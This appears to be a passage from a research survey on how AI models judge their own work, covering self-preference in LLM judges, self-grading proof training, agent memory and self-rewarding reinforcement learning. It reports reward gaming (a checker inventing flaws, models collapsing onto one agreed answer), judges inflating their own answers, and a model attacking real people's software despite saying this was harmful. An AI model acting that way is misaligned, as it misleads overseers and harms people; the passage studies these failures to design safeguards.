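The self-preference that remained after accounting for question difficulty varied between models. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer 54% of the time, 20 percentage points more often than it chose another model's wrong answer. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own 28% of the time, slightly less often than another model's. On a broad multiple-choice test, the gap for Qwen2.5 rose steadily with size, from 3 points with 3 billion weights to 19 points with 72 billion. Stronger models may therefore have more real self-preference, even though most of what earlier studies measured came from the difficulty of the questions.

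An agent that checks its own work can approve a wrong answer either because it favors its own output or because the question is hard. The remedy depends on the cause. Using a model from another company as the judge addresses self-preference, since that model didn't write the answer, but it may also get a hard question wrong.

### Training a model to grade its own proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried to train good self-checking directly. Developers usually train models on mathematics by rewarding correct final answers, but a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning. Models trained this way often accepted proofs with obvious flaws. When the researchers asked a model to write a proof and grade it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate checker easily found mistakes.

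They first trained that separate checker on sample proofs that mathematicians had scored as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, or 0 for fatally flawed. The checker had to list the flaws it found and predict the score. Its reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s* was the mathematicians' score and *s*′ was the checker's prediction.

The checker could earn this reward in full by predicting the right low score for a bad proof, even if it invented the flaws. The researchers therefore trained another model to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score, and multiplied the checker's reward by that model's rating. The average rating of the checker's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before.

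The model that writes proofs then learned to grade itself. It earned 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the quality of its self-assessment, which itself depended on both an accurate score and real flaws. For proofs that are either fully right or fatally wrong, the reward works out as follows:

| Proof | The model's own verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1.00 |
| Right | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
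| Wrong | Fatally flawed, with the real flaws listed | 0.24 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 |

A model does best to repair any flaw it spots before finishing a proof, and if it has failed to find a proof, it does better to admit that. As the proofs improved, their errors became too subtle for a single check to catch, so the program ran many checks on each proof and had the model confirm any reported flaw. In the last two rounds of training, automatic scores from these checks entirely replaced the mathematicians' scores.

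For the hardest problems, the finished model kept a pool of 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and used the reported flaws to write better versions. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Human experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. When it didn't fully solve a problem, it could usually identify what was wrong with its proof.

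If the checks' mistakes are independent, a flaw that each check misses 90% of the time has only a 0.1% chance of surviving 64 checks. However, the search can write about 8,200 revised proofs for one problem. If they all contained such flaws, around ten would pass by luck. A flaw that the model can never detect would pass every time. The experts' grades show that flawed proofs seldom passed on competition problems, but not how the method would perform on research mathematics, where the model is more likely to rely on a false belief that affects every check.

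The method also started from human scores for a kind of work that experts largely agree on. To use the method, the shop would have to find people who score refund decisions as consistently as mathematicians score proofs.

### Proof checkers and second solutions

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI therefore withdrew 0.4% of the manuscripts within a day, but that figure doesn't measure how many contain errors. Because one sign error led to three withdrawals, the case also shows why an agent should be especially careful with results it plans to reuse.

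A proof checker would reject a step that depends on the wrong sign. For some of the most important results of 2026, nobody has to rely on a model's opinion of its own proof. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) cites AI solutions to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and to a long-standing conjecture about percolation. Both have formal proofs. A computer has also checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude and Alpöge found in November. People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches the original conjecture. If somebody defined primes to include 1, the checker would correctly confirm theorems about the wrong numbers. But reading one statement and its definitions takes far less work than reading the whole proof.

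Physics calculations rarely come with formal proofs, so Chandra and colleagues compared answers instead. They collected 50 unpublished research problems, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. They asked for hard-to-guess numbers, partly to avoid using a language model as a judge, which would have added errors. GPT-6 Astra, with web access, got 49 right.

Astra at first seemed to have got several more problems wrong. When Chandra and colleagues consulted the experts who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and in every case the corrected solution agreed with Astra's. Astra had solved the problems separately, without reviewing the experts' work, and the disagreements showed people where to look for errors. Two independent calculations are unlikely to produce the same wrong number by chance, so solving a problem again is often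 a better check than rereading the first solution. Here it cost less than $3 per problem, far less than a day of an expert's time.

This method finds errors only where the two solutions differ. A mistake that Astra shared with an expert would have counted as a right answer. Even models from different companies sometimes make the same mistake. In one problem about black holes, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, working without the web, all calculated lengths where the problem required areas, so a majority vote would have accepted the lengths. In another problem, Claude Opus 5.5 drew the same wrong conclusion about an infinite series in both of its attempts, so the second attempt would have seemed to confirm the first.

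*PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of theoretical physics research, points out that getting the right number doesn't prove that an analytical argument is valid. This may not matter to someone who only needs the number, but an agent that saves a flawed argument for later use could carry the flaw into other problems.

### Work without a checkable answer

Medical advice is a good test of judgment about open-ended work because good answers differ in tone, emphasis and caution as well as in their facts. Pombal and colleagues studied judges on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by people. No program could give the correct verdicts, so they used the majority vote of five models as a reference. Judges' preference for their own answers changed some models' scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points more than the panel did. This preference was stronger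 for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for criteria about accuracy. But Llama 4 Maverick wrongly passed its own answers less often than other models' answers.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a more uniform pattern using a different measure, which compares how a judge ranks its own medical answer with how outside judges rank it. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did, even a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, and judges favored other models from their own family about as much as they favored themselves.

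*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) seems to show the opposite. On a task with no correct answer, self-preference disappeared when judges didn't know who had produced what. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labeling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. But these judges scored selections, whereas the medical judges read whole answers. A model's writing reflects its standards for content and style, so it is likely to score its own text highly even without a label. If so, hiding the author's name removes the bias that comes from the label, but not the bias that comes from those shared standards.

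This makes self-checking least reliable for work the shop can't test. Suppose the agent drafts a reply to an angry customer and puts the apology at the end because it ranks the explanation as more important. It will probably rank them the same way when it reviews the draft. A panel of models from several companies reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference is greatest for criteria on which judges disagree, so the shop could send those cases to the owner and let the agent handle the rest.

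In research, agents seem to have a similar difficulty choosing problems, before there is any answer to check. Chandra and colleagues observe that agents asked to suggest new physics problems tend to dwell on details that people find uninteresting, and that they are not good at switching to an easier, related problem when the original is too hard. These are impressions from the researchers' own use of agents, and they say others may have had different experiences. Still, these impressions contrast sharply with the 49 right answers out of 50, though a physicist can check a calculation by repeating it and may need years to learn whether a problem was worth studying.

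Even when a model judges correctly, it may not act on its judgment. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports replays of a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real people's software. In the replays, the model often attacked even where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. If the shop's agent has to check each refund against the returns policy, a separate program should therefore block any refund that fails the check.

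## How wrong self-assessments enter memory and training

A separate program can block a bad refund, but it can't keep the shop's agent from learning the wrong lesson. To learn from a session without outside feedback, an agent has to decide for itself what worked, and that decision then becomes a note or a weight update. Unlike a bad refund, which costs the shop once, a wrong lesson can affect every later task that uses it.

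### The chance of reading a wrong lesson

Suppose an agent has stored 1,000 lessons, 100 of them wrong, and reads ten for each task. If each of the ten has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all are right is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the agent reads at least one wrong lesson in 65% of its tasks. If it reads only five, the figure is 41%.

Deletion helps if whoever reviews the lessons can tell which ones are wrong.

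| What happens to the 1,000 lessons | Share wrong afterwards | Chance that at least one of ten is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 65% |
| A good reviewer deletes 80 wrong lessons and 90 right ones | 2.4% | 22% |
| A reviewer with the agent's blind spots deletes 30 wrong lessons and 90 right ones | 8.0% | 56% |
| An outside test covers half of the lessons and removes the 50 wrong ones among them | 5.3% | 42% |

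An outside test can catch errors the agent misses when it judges its own work, but not every rule can be tested this way. A shelf price can confirm or refute the rule about cents, for example, but there is no such test for a rule about calming angry customers.

Wrong lessons also tend to come in groups. If the agent concludes from the price of one espresso machine that all prices are in cents, it may go on to write wrong lessons about refunds, shipping fees and revenue. Tasks about parcels would be unaffected, but a task about money might load all four lessons, which would look well supported because they agree with each other.

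Recording sources helps with such groups. If each lesson names the sessions and earlier lessons behind it, an agent that discovers the mistake about the espresso machine can find everything that depends on it. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related safeguard, requiring the agent to cite specific evidence for each lesson. For example, the agent might have to point to three failures before noting that a service is unreliable, whereas the shop's agent could have cited only one row.

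### Agents that repeat their own mistakes

Reflexion, a 2023 method by Noah Shinn and colleagues, did much to popularize written lessons. After a failed attempt, the agent writes down what it thinks went wrong and tries again with that text in its context. Some of the gains relied directly on outside feedback. On factual questions, for instance, a program checked the agent's answer against the correct one and gave the agent the result. In programming, however, the agent ran tests it had written itself, so a faulty program could pass a bad test. On one set of Python problems where this happened often, Reflexion did slightly worse than the model without it.

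Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured what happens when an agent keeps its mistakes as examples. Three agents each worked through 1,200 to 2,400 tasks. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned the path of a car, and one identified attacks on a network. The agents started with 100 to 180 examples and loaded the most similar ones for each new task. The researchers compared four rules for what to add to these examples.

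| What the memory kept | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every new attempt as well | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| New attempts that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| New attempts that matched the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

On hospital records, storing only the attempts a model approved worked much better than storing every attempt. In driving, the agent that relied on a model's approval did worse than the agent that learned nothing. The agents tended to copy stored outputs, right or wrong, and copied them more closely when the stored task was more similar to the new one. In another driving test, the researchers kept the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's stored paths with correct ones. The benefit of this change grew over time, except when only correct attempts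 had entered the memory.

Deleting examples that had tended to lead to bad results could help or hurt, depending on how the program judged those results. Deletion raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7% when the program used correct answers to judge results, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when the program used a language model. Most of these experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a current model would probably judge better.

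*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an agent can re-derive a rule that someone was right to delete. Suppose the shop's agent has divided prices by 100 in 20 revenue reports before someone deletes the rule about cents. The next dreaming session reads the 20 transcripts, finds the same division in each, and writes the rule again.

Wang and colleagues therefore keep transcripts and their outcomes but no rules. For each new task, the agent may write fresh guidance from similar transcripts, which the program then discards. Across three models and three benchmarks, this method averaged 59.9% success, compared with 53.5% for an agent that reused the transcripts directly and 49.0% for one that stored rules. Storing the guidance instead of discarding it lowered success by 3 to 28 points in the four settings tested.

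These results show that stored rules can do harm, but not how much of the harm comes from rules that return after deletion. Wang and colleagues found that rules derived from transcripts with a harmful rule in the background were usually more likely to be harmful themselves. They note that the background rule may not be the cause, since difficult tasks could produce the same pattern. In a more direct test, an agent completed 23% of 30 tasks with no lessons, 40% with correct ones and 20% with wrong ones. The agent completed only about one task fewer with wrong lessons than with none, so most of the gap between wrong and correct lessons came from the help that correct ones gave.

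Lessons also fail by being too broad. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that freely written lessons often improved results on similar tasks but did harm where they didn't apply, and that the vaguest lessons did the most harm. It proposes testing each lesson before storing it, both on the case it came from and on cases near the limits of where it should apply. For example, the rule "all prices are in cents" would have to give the right price for a mug, an espresso machine and a sale in yen. Without such upkeep, memory can do more harm than good. In *Hippo* (2026), a simple memory improved an agent's performance at first, but as it grew, it eventually made performance worse than having no memory.

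When an agent has actually fixed a mistake, the lesson can last. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), 76.9% of repaired mistakes stayed repaired when the agent next met the same task, compared with 52.4% for an agent that simply tried again. These figures cover only mistakes the agent repaired, so they are weak evidence of how often agents store bad lessons.

### Rewards that a model gives itself

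Reinforcement learning has the same weak point, because something has to decide which outputs to reward. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Weizhe Yuan and colleagues had a model write several answers to each request and score them itself. Training then made the best-scored answer more likely and the worst-scored one less likely. GPT-4 preferred the model's answers more often after each round, but they also grew longer, and judges tend to prefer longer answers.

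In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), introduced in 2025, the model answers a question many times, the most common final answer becomes the label, and training rewards every response that matches it. Other methods from 2025 reward the model's confidence, measured from the probabilities it gives to its own tokens.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that all these rewards strengthen what the model already favors. If the most common answer has probability *p*, then training fully on one round of votes would raise it to

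*p*′ = *rp*/(*rp* + 1 − *p*),

where *r* is greater than 1 and depends on how far training may move the model from its starting point. With *r* = 3, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 67%, 86% and 95% in three rounds, whether it is right or wrong. Real updates move only part of the way each time. When the researchers trained a small model on 25 problems separately, using a confidence reward, its preferred answer changed from wrong to right or the reverse in only three cases.

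It is therefore surprising how much TTRL improves models. Before the training, a model with 7 billion weights got 50.8% of a set of contest problems right by majority vote over 1,024 answers. After training on those votes, its single answers were right 68.1% of the time, so it had learned something that voting alone couldn't provide.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why a single wrong label has little effect in training. Training combines the updates from many problems, and in a typical batch a problem's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. The effect of many wrong labels depends on whether their errors push the weights in the same direction.

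To test this, the researchers changed about 20% of the correct rewards, either at random or by a rule that favored short answers, and compared the resulting update with the original. Random changes left the update's direction almost the same, with a cosine similarity of about 1, while the rule lowered the similarity to 0.29. When the rule changed 31% of the rewards, the similarity fell to −0.13, so training would have moved the model slightly away from the right answers. Errors from majority votes behaved like the random ones and mostly canceled out.

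A misunderstanding about prices would not cancel out, because it would affect every task involving money in the same way. Even on mathematics, training with correct answers worked better in the end than training with majority votes. In Wilson and colleagues' short training runs with one small model, majority-vote accuracy on new problems rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes as the reward and to 84.5% with correct answers.

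### From early gains to collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), rewarding a model for agreeing with itself at first worked about as well as rewarding it for correct answers. On the largest and hardest set of problems, however, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward for agreement rose sharply. By the end, the model was writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem.

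*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that received the full reward for wrong answers because all its attempts agreed on them. In one problem, its reasoning correctly found that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar. In another, it found the correct formula for the top speed of a wheel. It then gave 0 as the final answer to both.

The reward measured agreement between the model's attempts throughout. At first, agreement is a useful sign of correctness, because separate attempts seldom make the same mistake. But training rewards agreement however the model reaches it, and giving the same answer to every problem is easier than solving hard ones. Greenblatt saw this risk in letting training optimize against a model's own judgment.

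Confidence rewards fail in other ways. One such reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so a ten-token answer with each token at 90% scores 0.35, while a five-token answer scores 0.59. He et al. found that this reward led to answers that were too short, while rewarding average confidence per token led to repetition. They tuned five kinds of reward separately, and performance eventually declined in nearly every setting.

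The number of training problems matters too. With votes as the reward, He and colleagues saw no collapse with up to 128 problems but consistent collapse with 512 or more. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on weights that affect all problems at once. For problems with two possible answers, let *z*ᵢ be how strongly the model leans toward one of them on problem *i*. In each training step, *z*ᵢ changes on average by

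(*η*/*N*) × *F*(*z*ᵢ) + *ηλ*² × (average of *F* over all problems),

where *η* is the step size, *N* is the number of problems, *F* is the push toward the answer the model already favors, and *λ* is the influence of the shared weights. If half the problems lean each way, the shared pushes cancel at first. But while the model is still unsure, any chance imbalance grows. More problems mean a smaller separate push for each, so the problems take longer to settle and the imbalance has more time to take over. When Ding removed the shared effect from a small network, the collapse disappeared, and when Ding restored it, the collapse returned.

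Training on a small set of problems doesn't fully protect a model from reinforcing its own wrong answers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small model on a set of contest problems where its majority vote was almost always wrong. Agreement among its answers approached 100%, and accuracy fell to zero.

It is unclear how well these findings apply to leading models. He et al. found that larger models collapsed sooner than smaller ones from the same families, but the largest model they tested had only 8 billion weights. A stronger model's votes are also more often right. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a model with 7 billion weights gained 9.0 points on a mathematics test after training on its own votes, 8.5 after training on other models' votes, and 10.5 after training on correct answers. These early gains are encouraging, but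 they don't rule out a later collapse.

Shafayat and colleagues delayed or avoided the collapse in three ways. They stopped training when accuracy fell on a small set of problems with known answers, took the votes from a fixed earlier copy of the model, or trained only on the easiest third of the problems. Stopping early requires some known answers, though in their test 1% of the data was enough. A fixed copy can't drift toward a single answer, but its original mistakes stay in the labels.

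### What self-distillation inherits

On-policy self-distillation trains a model to match the predictions it makes when given extra context, so the model doesn't have to score itself. Patel counts this as an advantage in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, provided the model learns the right things from its context. If it doesn't, training copies its mistakes.

Suppose the shop's model has an 80% chance of correctly reading the espresso machine's stored price of 1999 as $1,999. With the wrong note about cents in its context, that chance drops to 5%. Self-distillation then trains the model to have the same 5% chance without the note. As training succeeds, the loss approaches zero because it measures only how well the model matches its teacher, so the training record would show no sign of the error.

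*On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) offers more favorable evidence, which suggests that the solutions shown to the teacher need not be correct. But the wrong solutions came from problems that the expert model had solved at least once, so they were probably near misses. Most of the practice answers also broke off before the final result, so a wrong result was unlikely to do much damage. In the shop example, by contrast, the wrong conclusion about prices is all there is to learn. The tests also covered only mathematics problems and models with 4 billion weights.

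Patel's weekly thumbs up would be a crude filter, since a week's work might produce 50 conclusions, five of them wrong. If the owner approves, the agent trains on all 50, and if not, it loses the 45 correct ones too. The owner may also approve work that turned out well despite a mistake, such as a refund that pleased the customer but was based on the wrong rule.

*Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the teacher's guidance only where it agrees with a verifier's verdict, to avoid reinforcing bad habits that the teacher rates as good. This safeguard is sensible, but it gives up the advantage of training without outside feedback.

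### When outside evidence arrives

The damage from a wrong lesson depends largely on how soon a check outside the model can catch it. If an agent stores a false mathematical lemma, a proof checker can reject it before the agent uses it again. In software, tests can catch many wrong lessons within minutes. These checks also stay equally strict as the model improves, unlike votes cast by the model itself, which change as the model does.

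A model may be able to train on its own judgments when answers are easy enough to check. He and colleagues tried this with puzzles in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, so checking a solution takes only arithmetic. About 200 steps into training, the model's judgments became less reliable, apparently because it had learned to produce wrong answers that it judged correct. They later recovered, and the model kept solving more puzzles. A version trained to follow instructions went from solving just over 60% of the puzzles to more than 80%. Models rewarded for confidence did much worse on the same kind of puzzle.

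Evidence about the shop's refunds arrives late and is vague. Suppose the agent concludes that generous refunds bring customers back. If it takes three months to find out and the agent handles ten refunds a day, it will make about 900 decisions based on the lesson before anyone can test it. Even then, if 36 of 100 customers who got generous refunds have returned, compared with 30 of 100 others, the difference could easily be chance. In the meantime, the agent can keep the lesson in its notes as a guess, with the date and a list of the refunds that relied on it, and the shop can leave the lesson out of any training.
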